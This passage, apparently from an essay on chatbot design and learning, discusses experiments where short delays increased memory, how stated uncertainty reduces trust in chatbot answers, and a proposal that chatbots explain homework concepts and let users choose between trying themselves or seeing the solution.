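Delays are a cruder method. In the picture-copying experiments, a two-second wait before the window opened made people look less often and remember more. In the second experiment, people who weren't expecting a test put 5.2 of eight pictures in the right place with the delay and 4.2 without it. With the delay, they also took about five seconds longer per arrangement, not counting the waiting. Nobody in these experiments used a chatbot, and a two-second wait is unlikely to make people write a whole essay themselves.

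Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot's answer less when it begins with "I am not sure". Showing uncertainty in this way could help people decide what to check, but it wouldn't help a student who gets correct answers and loses practice by relying on the chatbot.

Delays and restrictions make delegation slower or harder for everyone, including people who have nothing to gain from practice. A student may benefit from a chatbot that refuses to solve an equation, but an accountant with a deadline would only lose time. Maier and colleagues suggest that when someone pastes in a homework problem, the chatbot could explain the idea and then ask whether they want to try the problem themselves or see the full solution. This adds a few seconds for someone who just wants the answer, and it lets users decide, since they know whether they will need the skill.
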